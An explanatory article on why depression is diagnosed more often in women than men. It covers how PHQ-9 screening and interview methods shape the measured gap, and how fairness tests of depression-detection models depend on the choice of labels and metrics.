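# Gender differences in depression prevalence and diagnosis, and the fairness of depression detection models

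## Depression, automated detection and the terms of a fairness test

Depression is a common mental disorder whose main signs are a lasting low mood and a loss of interest in things a person used to enjoy. Surveys in many countries find it more often in women than in men. Researchers disagree about how much of that gap reflects a difference in illness, because the figures also depend on which symptoms surveys cover, what people are willing to report and what clinicians record.

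Computer scientists have built programs that detect depression from hospital notes, recorded speech, interview transcripts or social media posts. They train these programs on examples that people have already labeled for depression, so anything that distorts the labels for women or men can also distort the program's results. A fairness test compares a program's performance on women and men. To judge whether a difference is a fault, one needs to know what counted as depression, who decided whether each person had it, and which of several possible comparisons the test used.

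### What counts as depression

Most research starts from the definition of a major depressive episode in the DSM, the diagnostic manual of the American Psychiatric Association. UpToDate's *DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode* (2024) reprints the current text, which lists nine symptoms: depressed mood; a marked loss of interest or pleasure; a significant change in weight or appetite; sleeping too little or too much; visible agitation or slowing of movement; fatigue; feelings of worthlessness or excessive guilt; trouble thinking, concentrating or deciding; and recurrent thoughts of death or suicide, or a suicide attempt. A diagnosis requires at least five of the nine within the same two weeks, including at least one of depressed mood or loss of interest or pleasure.

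Besides being numerous enough for a diagnosis, the symptoms must be a change from how the person functioned before, and they must cause significant distress or interfere with work or social life. A clinician must rule out a drug or another medical condition as the cause, along with psychotic disorders that would explain the episode better. A past manic or hypomanic episode also excludes the diagnosis.

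Some 227 combinations of symptoms satisfy the five-symptom rule for depression, and two patients with the same diagnosis may have only one symptom in common. One may be sleepless, agitated and losing weight, while the other sleeps all day, moves slowly and gains weight. Women and men could therefore share a diagnosis but differ in their typical symptoms, which matters when a questionnaire or model counts some symptoms more heavily than others.

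### Interviews, questionnaires and records

The reference method in research is a diagnostic interview. In a semi-structured interview, such as the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM (SCID), an experienced clinician works through the criteria, rephrases questions and asks follow-up questions when an answer is unclear. A fully structured interview has a fixed script that someone without clinical training can read aloud. Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2020), in *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 scores do not accurately estimate depression prevalence*, report that fully structured interviews classify more people with mild symptoms as depressed than semi-structured interviews do, and fewer people with severe symptoms.

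Interviews take time and money, so clinics and surveys often use a self-report questionnaire instead. The most common in primary care is the PHQ-9, which Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001) tested. It has nine questions, one for each DSM symptom. Respondents mark how often each problem has bothered them over the past two weeks, from "not at all" (0) to "nearly every day" (3), so the total runs from 0 to 27. The usual cut-off for possible major depression is 10 or more.

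The cut-off and the five-symptom rule can give different results for the same person. Somebody who sleeps badly, feels exhausted and has no appetite nearly every day scores 9, and several days of poor concentration bring the total to 10, with neither depressed mood nor loss of interest. Kroenke and colleagues also describe a scoring rule that follows the DSM: five symptoms on more than half the days, one of them depressed mood or loss of interest, with thoughts of death or self-harm counting at any frequency. A person can meet that rule with a total of 9, which is below the cut-off. The score also leaves out impairment and other medical causes, and it relies entirely on the patient's answers. Under the DSM, a clinician may count tearfulness that other people have observed in somebody who does not report feeling sad, but the PHQ-9 has no way to include such observations.

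To check the cut-off, mental health professionals interviewed 580 of the primary care patients by telephone, without knowing their scores. They found major depression in 41. Of those 41, 36 had scored 10 or more, which is a sensitivity of 88 per cent, and 88 per cent of everybody else had scored below 10. That is a good result for nine questions. But 67 people without major depression had also scored 10 or more, so only 36 of the 103 high scorers, about a third, had the condition the cut-off is meant to find. (About half of the 67 had a milder depressive disorder.)

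Negeri, Levis and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression*, pooled data on 44,503 people from 100 studies. Compared with semi-structured interviews, a cut-off of 10 correctly identified 85 per cent of people with major depression (sensitivity) and 85 per cent of people without it (specificity). Compared with fully structured interviews, sensitivity dropped to 64 per cent, so a questionnaire's apparent accuracy depends partly on which interview researchers use as the reference. Specificity was a median of 3 percentage points higher in men, which means that women without major depression are slightly more likely than men without it to score 10 or above.

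All this matters more because people often use the score in place of a diagnosis, not only to decide whom to interview. *Depression Prevalence in Adolescents and Adults*, a US government report (Brody and Hughes, 2025), defines depression as a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more. In the 44 studies that Levis and colleagues pooled, about twice as many people met that definition as had depression according to the SCID.

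A recorded diagnosis is what a clinician has entered in a patient's file, in words or as a code from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). It exists only if the person sought care and the clinician recognised the problem. Sometimes it records only a suspicion, and a code that appears once may mark a depression that the clinician considered and then ruled out. Xian, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *GWAS analysis of a depression cohort defined by an EHR-phenotyping algorithm*, counted a patient as a case only if the file held two diagnoses 30 to 180 days apart.

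### What the models take in and put out

In medical informatics, a phenotype is a condition that researchers look for in patient records, and a depression phenotype classifier is a model that labels a patient's record as showing depression or not. In *A Comparison of Rule-Based and Deep Learning Models for Patient Phenotyping*, Gehrmann, Dernoncourt and colleagues (2017) used 1,610 discharge summaries, which doctors write when a patient leaves hospital, from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital. Clinicians marked each summary for ten conditions. Following their guide, they marked depression if a summary contained a diagnosis of depression, a prescription for an antidepressant, or a description of an intentional overdose, suicide or self-harm attempt.

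Unlike the DSM's criteria, that target has no two-week window or minimum symptom count, and it would include a patient who takes an antidepressant for nerve pain.

The best model in that study turned each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that words with similar uses had similar numbers. It then passed filters over every run of two to five words, kept each filter's strongest response in the note, and combined those responses into a single value between 0 and 1. In *The effects of gender bias in word embeddings on patient phenotyping*, Sogancioglu, Kaya and Salah used a simpler method, averaging the embeddings of all the words in a note and training a standard classifier on the averages. With averaging, every "she" and "his" shifts the input a little, whether or not it is relevant to the diagnosis. Large language models can now do the same job, and *Labeling Clinical Notes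 With Large Language Models* covers 46 of them. Xian's team used no notes, only rules applied to diagnosis codes, procedure codes and prescriptions.

Other detectors don't use medical records. In *Large Language Model in Automatic Depression Detection*, Ling and Chorney (2026) tested whether language models small enough to run locally could identify depressed speakers from interview transcripts. Other systems use video, social media posts or the sound of a person's voice.

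A phenotype classifier relies on what clinicians recorded. If a man's doctor never noticed or recorded his depression, the correct label under the annotation guide is "no", however ill he was. A model that works from speech or posts uses the person's own words, so it might detect depression that nobody recorded. But it has to infer depression from what people say and how they say it, which may differ between women and men for reasons unrelated to depression.

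### Error rates in an invented clinic

Suppose a clinic runs a model on 1,000 women and 1,000 men and knows for certain who is depressed. Real studies have only a label, such as a diagnostic code or a questionnaire score. The numbers below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed, model flags them | 144 | 72 |
| Depressed, model misses them | 56 | 28 |
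| Not depressed, model flags them | 72 | 36 |
| Not depressed, model does not flag them | 728 | 864 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate, which clinicians call sensitivity, is the share of depressed people whom the model flags. It is 72 per cent for both women (144 out of 200) and men (72 out of 100).

The false positive rate is the share of people without depression whom the model flags. It is 9 per cent for women (72 out of 800) and 4 per cent for men (36 out of 900). Specificity is 100 per cent minus the false positive rate.

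The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are depressed. It is 67 per cent for both women (144 of 216) and men (72 of 108).

### Five definitions of fairness

Demographic parity means the model flags women and men at the same rate. Here it flags 21.6 per cent of the women and 10.8 per cent of the men, so parity fails. The measure does not depend on who is ill, so even a model that made no mistakes would fail it, because it would flag 200 women and 100 men.

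Equal opportunity means that women and men have the same true positive rate. The invented model passes, at 72 per cent each. Equalised odds adds the condition that the false positive rates match, and on that the model fails, at 9 per cent against 4. If Y is the person's true state, Z the model's answer and G the gender, equalised odds requires

P(Z = 1 | Y = y, G = woman) = P(Z = 1 | Y = y, G = man)

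for y = 1 (depressed) and for y = 0 (not depressed), while equal opportunity requires it for y = 1 only. Studies often report such comparisons as a ratio of the smaller rate to the larger, with 1 as the ideal. The ratio of false positive rates here is 4/9, or 0.44. That number hides which gender has more false alarms, and it would be the same if the rates were 0.9 and 0.4 per cent.

Calibration requires that, among people to whom the model gives a risk of x per cent, x per cent of the women and x per cent of the men are depressed. Suppose the model gives a risk of 67 per cent to everybody it flags and 5 per cent to everybody else. The 67 per cent score is accurate for both genders, but the 5 per cent score understates the women's risk and overstates the men's. Among people without a flag, 56 of 784 women (about 7 per cent) and 28 of 892 men (about 3 per cent) are depressed.

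Sogancioglu, Mosteiro and colleagues, who interviewed clinicians for *Fairness in AI-Based Mental Health*, point out that in practice a model cannot satisfy all the fairness measures at once. A difference in prevalence between groups is enough to make several of them conflict.

Counterfactual token fairness means that the model's answer stays the same when only the gender words in a text change. A tester copies each of the 2,000 notes with the gender words swapped, runs the model on both versions and counts the mismatches. If 60 of the 2,000 pairs get different answers, the mismatch ratio is 3 per cent. If the model flags the female version in 50 of those 60, it leans towards flagging women. This kind of fairness cannot be worked out from the table, because the same counts could occur with a mismatch ratio of 3 per cent or zero.

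The result of a swap test depends on which words are swapped. Sogancioglu and colleagues swapped six pairs in their phenotyping study: he/she, man/woman, his/her, him/her, male/female, and the "Sex: M" or "Sex: F" line in the note. A mention of a husband or a prostate would remain unchanged. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of five language models that rated the urgency of emergency patients, shows how much the choice of words can matter. In DeepSeek-V3.1, changing the gender word alone tilted the ratings, with a female-to-male ratio of 1.57. In Gemini-3-Flash, the same change gave a ratio of 1.00, and a tilt appeared only when the patient's name changed as well. The audit also treats parity between groups, stability under swaps and calibration by gender as separate properties, each of which needs its own test.

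### Two meanings of "bias"

Much of this literature uses "bias" to mean a measured difference between groups, whereas in ordinary speech the word means an unfair one. The invented model flags twice as many women as men, which is a bias in the measured sense. Whether it is unfair depends on facts outside the model. If the clinic really has 200 depressed women and 100 depressed men, the difference in flags matches the difference in illness. If the 100 are only the men whose depression a doctor noticed, some of the 864 unflagged men listed in the table as not depressed are ill, and the two-to-one ratio is partly an error.

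A claim about which gender a model favours also needs a stated measure. If a flag leads to treatment, this model favours women, because they get more flags. But it disadvantages women who are not depressed, because it wrongly flags them more than twice as often as men who are not depressed.

A model that changes its answer after a gender swap is not always wrong to do so. The change is hard to defend in a phenotype classifier, because the annotation guide bases the label on a diagnosis, a prescription or an act of self-harm, and swapping the gender in the text changes none of these. But if depression really is more common in one gender, then gender carries some information for a model that estimates risk from a vague complaint. In the clinician study, Sogancioglu and colleagues warn that leaving out sex or age for the sake of fairness can make a medical model less accurate. Whether a model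 should use that information is a moral question that error rates can't settle.

### Sex and gender

"Sex" usually refers to biology and "gender" to social identity and roles, but researchers can seldom separate the two in the data. Brody and Hughes report results by "sex", for "females" and "males". Studies of hospital notes take gender from a line such as "Sex: F". The clinician study uses the words interchangeably, as is common in fairness research, while noting that gender is a complex social and cultural construct. Below, "gender" means the category, woman or man, that a survey, record or dataset gives for a person, and "sex" is used only for biological explanations. Nearly all the datasets have only those two categories, so their results cannot show how well a model works for non-binary people. Which group a transgender person appears in depends on what someone entered on a form.

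## How much more common depression is in women

In 1977 Myrna Weissman and Gerald Klerman reported that about twice as many women as men had depression, both among patients and in the general community. Two to one has been the standard figure ever since. Later surveys nearly all find a higher rate in women, but the size of the difference varies with age, country and method. Some figures quoted as "twice as common" are odds ratios, which overstate how much more common a condition is.

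### The pooled estimates

The broadest evidence comes from two linked 2017 meta-analyses, with data from more than 90 countries. (A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies and gives the more precise ones more weight.) One covered diagnoses of major depression and the other covered scores on symptom questionnaires. The researchers accepted only nationally representative samples and left out clinic patients, because a gap among patients might only reflect women seeking help more often. They counted only diagnoses based on an interview with the participant, which ruled out insurance claims, antidepressant use, questionnaire cut-offs and people's own reports of what a doctor had told them.

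The diagnosis analysis, which drew on 65 articles and about 1.7 million people, gave an odds ratio of 1.95 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.88 to 2.03). The odds of depression are the number of people who have it divided by the number who don't, and the odds ratio is the women's odds divided by the men's.

In the symptom analysis, which covered 95 articles and about 1.9 million people, women's average score was 0.27 standard deviations higher than men's (d = 0.27). Statisticians usually call a d of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium, so the two groups' scores overlap heavily. If scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman would outscore a randomly chosen man about 58 per cent of the time.

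A small difference between women's and men's average depression scores can produce a large gender ratio among the people with the highest scores. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, but the women's average is 0.27 standard deviations higher. If 10 per cent of men score above a cut-off, 15.6 per cent of women will, a ratio of 1.56. If only 2 per cent of men score above a stricter cut-off, 3.7 per cent of women will, a ratio of 1.86. These numbers are only an illustration, because real depression scores bunch near zero and don't follow a bell curve. But they show that the ratio can depend on how severe a case has to be to be counted, even when the underlying difference stays the same.

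Published figures may slightly overstate the gender gap. More than half of the diagnosis estimates came from data that researchers supplied on request, and these gave an odds ratio of 1.83, compared with 2.09 for the published estimates. However, formal tests found no significant publication bias, and most of the articles were about depression in general, so the researchers had little reason to favour a large gender gap.

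### Why "twice as common" can mean 1.6

The US government's figures come from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey and use a PHQ-9 cut-off of 10. For August 2021 to August 2023, Brody and Hughes report depression in 16.0 per cent of females and 10.1 per cent of males aged 12 and over. These figures give a prevalence ratio of 1.58. The odds of depression are 0.190 (16.0/84.0) for females and 0.112 (10.1/89.9) for males, which gives an odds ratio of 1.70.

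The newest worldwide estimates come from the Global Burden of Disease project, which combines surveys from many countries in a statistical model. The project's paper *Updated trends in the global prevalence and burden of mental disorders, 1990–2023* (2026) estimates the prevalence of major depressive disorder in 2023 at 3,432 per 100,000 females and 2,200 per 100,000 males, adjusted for differences in age structure. An estimated 144 million females and 92 million males had the disorder that year.

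NHS England's *Adult Psychiatric Morbidity Survey* of 2023/4, a national survey, interviewed people using the Clinical Interview Schedule-Revised, a set of scripted questions that covers depression and several anxiety disorders. *Common mental health conditions*, the survey's chapter on these disorders by Liubertiene, Sloman and colleagues, reports that 24.2 per cent of women and 15.4 per cent of men had at least one of them. These figures are for depression and anxiety combined.

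| Population | What counted as a case | Women (%) | Men (%) | Prevalence ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 12 and over, 2021–23 | PHQ-9 of 10 or more, past two weeks | 16.0 | 10.1 | 1.58 | 1.70 |
| US, ages 12–19 | same | 26.5 | 12.2 | 2.17 | 2.60 |
| US, ages 20–39 | same | 19.0 | 14.3 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| World, 2023 | major depressive disorder, past month or less | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.56 | 1.58 |
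| England, 2023/4 | depression or an anxiety disorder, by interview | 24.2 | 15.4 | 1.57 | 1.75 |

The odds ratio is always further from 1 than the prevalence ratio, and the distance grows as the condition becomes more common. In the worldwide row, where few people are depressed at any one time, the two ratios almost coincide. Among American teenagers they differ a good deal, and somebody who read the odds ratio of 2.60 as "2.6 times as common" would be wrong by a wide margin. If p is the share of men who are depressed, the conversion is

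prevalence ratio = odds ratio / (1 + p × (odds ratio − 1)).

An odds ratio of 1.95 therefore means a prevalence ratio of 1.86 if 5 per cent of men are depressed, and 1.78 if 10 per cent are. The prevalence ratio falls to 1.6 only if 23 per cent of men are depressed, far above the share in any row of the table. So mistaking the odds ratio for a prevalence ratio explains only part of the difference between "twice" and 1.6.

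In some data, depression is about twice as common in women as in men even when measured by the prevalence ratio. *Is the US Gender Gap in Depression Changing Over Time?* (Platt, Bates and colleagues, 2021) pooled US national surveys that used diagnostic criteria and found a prevalence ratio of 2.01 (confidence interval 1.88 to 2.14). More than a third of the pooled estimates came from people aged 10 to 19, among whom the gap is widest. Nearly all the estimates counted anyone who had been depressed in the past year, whereas the PHQ-9 covers the past two weeks.

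The questionnaire can also shrink the ratio, because it flags many people who are not depressed. Suppose that 8 per cent of women and 4 per cent of men have major depression, and that the PHQ-9 has the 85 per cent sensitivity and specificity that Negeri and colleagues found against semi-structured interviews. It would then flag 20.6 per cent of women and 17.8 per cent of men, a ratio of 1.16 instead of 2. Most of the people flagged in both groups would be false positives, which are about equally common in women and men in this example. The effect in a real survey depends on the true error rates, and Negeri and colleagues found slightly more false positives among women, which would raise the ratio. Even so, a ratio based on a cut-off score is not an estimate of the ratio that interviews would find.

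### Age

Age explained more of the variation in the estimates than any other factor tested in the 2017 study, accounting for 27 per cent in the diagnosis results and 11 per cent in the symptom results.

| Age | Odds ratio, diagnosis | d, symptom score |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (diagnosis), 8–12 (symptoms) | 2.37 | 0.09 |
| 13–15 | 3.02 | 0.35 |
| 16–19 | 2.69 | 0.41 |
| 20–29 | 1.93 | 0.30 |
| 30–39 | 1.83 | 0.23 |
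| 40–49 | 1.71 | 0.21 |
| 50–59 | 1.80 | 0.19 |
| 60–69 | 1.79 | 0.25 |
| 70 and over (symptoms: 70–79) | 2.02 | 0.23 |

Before age 12, girls and boys report almost the same level of symptoms. The difference then grows quickly, from d = 0.14 at age 12 to 0.38 at 14 and a peak of 0.47 at 16. The odds ratio for diagnoses peaks earlier, at 13 to 15. It is already 2.37 at age 12, though that figure is based on only two estimates. Earlier accounts, which relied heavily on one sample from New Zealand, reported that the gap in diagnoses appeared between 13 and 15 and then widened until 18. In the pooled data, the gap starts earlier and does not widen after 15.

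The gap narrows in the twenties and then stays roughly level for the rest of adult life. The US survey shows the same general pattern. Brody and Hughes found a depression rate of 26.5 per cent among females aged 12 to 19, more than twice the male rate of 12.2 per cent. At ages 20 to 39 the rates were 19.0 per cent for females and 14.3 per cent for males, which was not a significant difference. The gap is smaller in the older group because the female rate is lower and the male rate slightly higher, although the difference between the two male rates could be due to chance. The survey compared different people at one point in time, however, so it can't show how depression rates change in a given group as it ages.

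The adult plateau is more contested than the teenage peak. A smaller meta-analysis of community samples, *"Female Preponderance" of Depression in Non-clinical Populations*, found that the gap in symptoms increased from the age of 30. The review *The Gender Difference in Depression* found ten studies that compared the gap across age groups, of which three reported a narrower gap among the elderly, three a wider one and four no change. Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies divided up age. Some compared everybody under 50 or 55 with everybody older, which can't detect changes among younger adults. The larger and nationally representative samples support a plateau, but an evaluator with data on elderly patients should look for figures from a similar population before assuming that the gap is stable.

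### Country and questionnaire

The World Health Organization's World Mental Health Surveys used the same diagnostic interview with 89,037 participants in 18 countries. Women's odds of a depressive episode in the past year were 1.2 to 2.7 times men's, depending on the country. The ratios for single age groups within a country vary much more. The 2017 meta-analyses include an odds ratio of 0.83 for Nigerians aged 18 to 34, meaning that men had the higher rate, and one of 6.29 for Spaniards over 65. Such extreme values usually come from samples with few depressed men, in which a handful of cases can double the ratio.

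The 2017 analysis found a larger gap in diagnoses in countries where more women used contraception and where women's literacy was closer to men's, although many researchers had expected a larger gap where women have less power. The odds ratio for diagnosis was also a little higher in rich countries (2.00) than in others (1.82). One speculative explanation is that women compare themselves with men more often where the two mix freely, and so rate themselves as more depressed. The national measures explained only 3 to 5 per cent of the variation, and none of the equity measures predicted the gap in symptom scores. Diagnostic interviews also follow Western ideas of depression and may miss forms it takes elsewhere.

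*The gender health gap in Europe's ageing societies* measured depressive symptoms in a survey of older Europeans using the EURO-D scale. It found the widest gender gap in southern Europe and a relatively small one in the north. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that equality widens the gap, although the survey covered a different age group and used a different measure.

The size of the gap also varies with the questionnaire. In the 2017 symptom analysis, the average difference was 0.20 with the Beck Depression Inventory, 0.25 with the Center for Epidemiologic Studies Depression Scale (CES-D), and 0.31 with all other instruments combined. In the US data of Platt and colleagues, the gap was about 0.13 standard deviations wider in surveys that used the PHQ-9 than in surveys that used the CES-D, a large shift when the pooled difference is only 0.22.

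The gender gap also varies between surveys that use the same questionnaire. In three German national surveys that used the PHQ-9, the difference ranged from −0.05 to 0.18 depending on age in 2006, was 0.06 overall in 2008, and was 0.25 to 0.30 at every age in 2010. German women's lives can't have changed enough in four years to explain this, so something about the samples or the way the researchers ran the surveys probably affected the result.

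### Is the gap changing?

Platt and colleagues examined whether the gender gap in depression in the United States changed between 1982 and 2017. They collected 144 estimates from national samples with 813,189 participants and ran a meta-regression, which tests whether study results vary with features such as the year, the participants' age or the instrument. The gap did not change among adults, but it widened among people aged 10 to 19. In that age group, the ratio of girls' prevalence to boys' grew by about 5 per cent per survey year relative to the ratio among people over 60 (confidence interval 1 to 8 per cent). Symptom scores showed the same pattern.

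The 2017 multi-country analysis of diagnoses found that the gender gap in depression widened slightly, from an odds ratio of 1.84 in surveys from 1991 to 1996 to 2.17 in surveys from 2009 to 2014. Survey year explained only 2 per cent of the variation in the gap. The most recent surveys include at least 15 estimates for Americans aged 12 to 17, so some of the increase may come from having more teenagers in the data. The gender gap in symptom scores showed no trend over time.

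Depression has become more common since then in both genders. Brody and Hughes report that the share of Americans scoring 10 or more rose from 8.2 per cent in 2013–2014 to 13.1 per cent in 2021–2023, with similar increases among females and males. The size of the rise is uncertain because the survey switched to asking the depression questions by computer with recorded audio, and people may admit more to a computer than to an interviewer. In England, the share of people aged 16 to 64 with a common mental health condition rose from 17.6 per cent in 2007 to 22.6 per cent in 2023/4, and NHS England reports a higher share among women in every round.

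Between 1990 and 2023, the Global Burden of Disease estimates of depression prevalence worldwide rose by 43 per cent for females and 39 per cent for males, so the female-to-male ratio rose only from 1.51 to 1.56. The uncertainty ranges for both increases are very wide, roughly 10 to 90 per cent, so this is not evidence that the gap is widening. The model is also poorly suited to detecting changes in particular age groups, because when a study gave results by age and by sex but not by both together, the researchers applied its overall sex ratio to every age. This would flatten a peak in the ratio among teenagers.

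### Why the rates might really differ

How surveys measure depression may explain some of the difference. Researchers have proposed several causes for the rest, and these can operate together, since one can act through another.

The gender gap in depression opens at about the age of puberty, so hormones are a plausible cause. But the timing alone is weak evidence, because girls' social lives change at the same time. One theory is that girls who mature early are more prone to depression because their peers sexually harass them more, which would make puberty only an indirect cause. A purely biological theory would also have to explain why the gap narrows in the twenties, long before menopause.

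Genes also do not easily explain the gap. Brothers and sisters inherit most of their chromosomes from the same pool, so an ordinary risk gene raises the rate of depression in both. A gene would produce a gap only if it sat on a sex chromosome or had a stronger effect in one sex, and geneticists can look for such effects by analysing women and men separately. Gene frequencies barely change in a generation, so inheritance alone cannot explain why the gap widened among American teenagers within 35 years, though it could explain part of the gap that stays constant.

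**Adversity and violence.** Financial hardship and violent victimisation are both associated with depression in women and in men, so women should have more depression if they experience more of either. In the US survey, Brody and Hughes found depression in 26.0 per cent of females and 17.4 per cent of males from families below the poverty line, compared with 8.8 and 6.1 per cent in the highest income group. Men from poor families had about twice the rate of women from well-off ones. The ratio between women and men, however, was about 1.5 in the poorest group and 1.4 in the richest, so poverty raises both rates but changes the ratio little.

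There is less evidence on violence. The 2017 researchers planned to test whether the gap was larger in countries where more women had suffered violence from a partner, but they dropped the analysis because too few countries had data. The Global Burden of Disease model uses sexual violence against children to help predict a country's rate of depression. This supports a link between violence and a country's overall rate of depression, but it doesn't show how much of the difference between women and men is due to violence.

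**Social position.** Platt, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in the depression gender gap from 1992 to 2014*, examined the idea that the gap reflects the roles, responsibilities and opportunities open to women and men. Women in the United States have made large gains in education and paid work since the mid-twentieth century, so if lack of opportunity causes the gap, it should have shrunk. In the team's later meta-regression, the adult gap did not shrink.

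The theory could still hold if better jobs reduce some stresses but combining a job with most of the housework adds enough others to cancel out the benefit. This is possible, but it makes the theory hard to refute. Data on older Europeans provide a different kind of evidence. The gap shrank after researchers adjusted for other characteristics of the participants, and in the oldest group it was no longer significant.

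The community meta-analysis that found a growing gap after 30 concluded that the pattern fits social roles and not a biological explanation, because inequality in jobs, housework and family care builds up in adulthood. This argument depends on the gap growing after 30, but in the larger 2017 analyses the gap doesn't grow after that age.

Girls are more likely than boys to cope with distress by going over it again and again, which psychologists call rumination. More generally, people who explain bad events in a hopeless or self-blaming way are more prone to depression when something goes wrong. This way of thinking becomes a stable trait only at around 10 to 12 and begins to predict depression reliably at about 14, an age when the gap is widening. Studies of students and adults support the link between thinking style, stress and depression. Researchers lack good evidence on whether the difference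 in coping narrows in the twenties, as it should if coping drives the gap.

Platt and colleagues judge that social stress has the most robust support of these explanations. That ranking seems fair, but none of the evidence here shows how much of the gap is due to each cause, such as hormones or stress. Research on the gap's recent widening among teenagers is even less settled. Online harassment has become more common and girls experience more of it than boys, but studies of social media use and depressed mood have given inconsistent results.

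For testing a model, whether the gender difference is real matters more than what causes it. The ratios above may be too high if men express depression through anger or heavy drinking, which are not among the nine DSM symptoms.

### Choosing a ratio for an evaluation

To judge whether a model flags too many or too few women, an evaluator needs an expected female-to-male prevalence ratio from a population of the same age, in the same kind of setting, with the same measure of depression. With a PHQ-9 cut-off of 10, the ratio is about 2.2 for American teenagers and about 1.3 for Americans aged 20 to 39, though the survey data for the older group are also consistent with a ratio of 1. The ratio is about 2 for past-year interview diagnoses in US samples and about 1.6 for current major depression worldwide.

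All these figures describe the general population. The ratio in a hospital or clinic could be higher or lower, because its patients have already decided to seek help and their records depend on what a clinician noticed. The evaluator has to estimate it from local data.

Expecting the wrong gender ratio can lead someone to misjudge a model. Brody and Hughes found depression in 19.0 per cent of women and 14.3 per cent of men among Americans in their twenties and thirties. If a model flagged the same percentages in a sample of that age group, with PHQ-9 scores as the labels, somebody who expected two depressed women for every depressed man would wrongly conclude that it misses depressed women.

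## How symptom questions and reporting affect the gap

All of these ratios depend on what researchers ask and what people are willing to answer. A survey would miss a depressed man who reacts mainly with anger, heavy drinking or recklessness, none of which is a DSM symptom of depression. It would also miss one who has the usual symptoms but doesn't report them. In both cases, the gap between women and men would look wider than it is. Researchers can ask extra questions about symptoms outside the DSM list, but detecting men who hide ordinary symptoms is harder because the evidence usually consists of their own answers.

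### Anger, drinking and risk-taking as symptoms

The best-known attempt to add symptoms is *The Experience of Symptoms of Depression in Men vs Women* by Martin, Neighbors and Griffith (2013). They reanalysed data from 5,692 people in the National Comorbidity Survey Replication, a US interview survey of mental disorders. They listed alternative symptoms from earlier writing on depressed men and kept those the survey covered. Their male-type scale had eight symptoms: irritability, anger attacks or aggression, disturbed sleep, alcohol or drug abuse, risk-taking, hyperactivity, stress and loss of interest. A "gender inclusive" scale added six traditional symptoms, such as sadness and tiredness.

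On the eight-symptom scale, 26.3 per cent of men and 21.9 per cent of women counted as depressed, which reverses the usual gap. On the fourteen-symptom scale, 30.6 per cent of men and 33.3 per cent of women did, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = .57). The researchers concluded that the disparity disappears when a survey counts both kinds of symptom.

The results for single symptoms are more mixed. According to PsychiatryOnline's *Do Men Experience Depression Differently From Women?* (2013), men reported more anger attacks, substance abuse and risk-taking, while women reported more stress, irritability, sleep problems and loss of interest. All four symptoms that women reported more often are on the male-type scale, so men's higher rate on that scale must come mostly from the three that men reported more often.

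The threshold is a bigger problem. The researchers kept the DSM's requirement of five symptoms, but the DSM lists nine symptoms and the inclusive scale lists fourteen. If each symptom affected 20 per cent of people independently, 2 per cent of people would have at least five out of nine, and 13 per cent would have at least five out of fourteen. Real symptoms cluster together, so these numbers are only an illustration, but the longer list helps to explain why nearly a third of Americans counted as depressed. *A Hypothesis of Gender Differences in Self-Reporting Symptom of Depression* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives much lower US figures, with 21.3 per cent of women and 12.9 per cent of men ever having had a major depressive episode. A looser threshold also tends to shrink the ratio between two groups, as the bell-curve example above showed, even if the added symptoms have nothing to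 do with gender.

The analysis also counted symptoms from any time in a person's life. Someone who drank too much at 20, had fits of rage at 30 and slept badly at 50 could have all three counted towards the total, whereas the DSM requires five symptoms within the same two weeks.

Women's rate was still 2.7 percentage points higher, so P = .57 does not show that the rates are equal either. The value is also oddly high. The 4.4-point difference on the shorter scale had P = .007, and if the longer scale had a similar margin of error, a 2.7-point difference should have had a P value of around .1.

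The most basic objection is that anger and drinking may not be symptoms of depression. Darrel Regier, then director of research at the American Psychiatric Association, told PsychiatryOnline that the researchers had simply asserted that these symptoms are the male equivalent. In his view, women have more depression, and men have more of some other conditions, such as substance use disorders and intermittent explosive disorder (repeated outbursts of uncontrolled anger). Adding enough items that the lower-scoring group reports more often can close a gap. If a scale for alcoholism also counted panic attacks and eating disorders, women's rate would move towards men's, but nobody would conclude that surveys had been missing female alcoholics.

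Shi and colleagues cite research in which having either depression or alcoholism doubled the odds of having the other, so drinking is a reasonable clue for a doctor to follow up. Counting it as a symptom of depression would require evidence that men with the alternative symptoms and few traditional ones resemble other depressed people in, for example, family history, course of illness or response to treatment. Martin and colleagues did not test this.

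### Scales for male depression

The theory of a distinct male depression comes from the Swedish island of Gotland, where a suicide prevention programme in the early 1980s trained doctors to recognise and treat depression. *Validation of a gender-specific binary depression screening version (GIDS-15)* (Pellowski, Ebert and Christiansen, 2025) recounts that suicides then fell significantly among women but hardly changed among men. The popular explanation was that depression is about equally common in both genders but looks different in men. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that depressed men did not go to the doctor.

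*Gender-Sensitive Depression Scales* (Jabłonka, Łądkowska et al., 2026) reviews the questionnaires that grew out of this theory. The 13-item Gotland Male Depression Scale combines low mood and poor sleep with irritability, aggression and drinking. The 22-item Male Depression Risk Scale (MDRS-22) covers emotional suppression, drug use, alcohol use, anger, physical complaints and risk-taking, and has a seven-item short form. The Gender-Sensitive Depression Screening (GSDS-26) covers both traditional and male-type symptoms and is meant for both genders. In its validation sample of 746 men and 341 women, men scored higher on average.

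Some evidence in the review suggests that these scales pick up men whom other questionnaires miss. Among 233 psychiatric outpatients, the Gotland scale detected depressive symptoms better than the PHQ-9 in men but worse in women. In a study of Australian men that used both the short MDRS and the PHQ-9, men with high MDRS scores had a raised risk of suicide even when their PHQ-9 scores were below the threshold.

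This last finding is the best evidence that a PHQ-9 cut-off misses men in serious trouble. But these men may not be depressed, because heavy drinking and recklessness can themselves raise the risk of suicide. Jabłonka and colleagues warn that the male-type symptoms overlap with substance use disorders and personality traits, and that most validation studies recruited people outside clinics and tested them only once. In a German online sample, the MDRS-22 identified men who reported distress, a diagnosed mental disorder or treatment only about as well as the PHQ-9 did. If the PHQ-9 missed many distressed men, the MDRS-22 would probably have done better.

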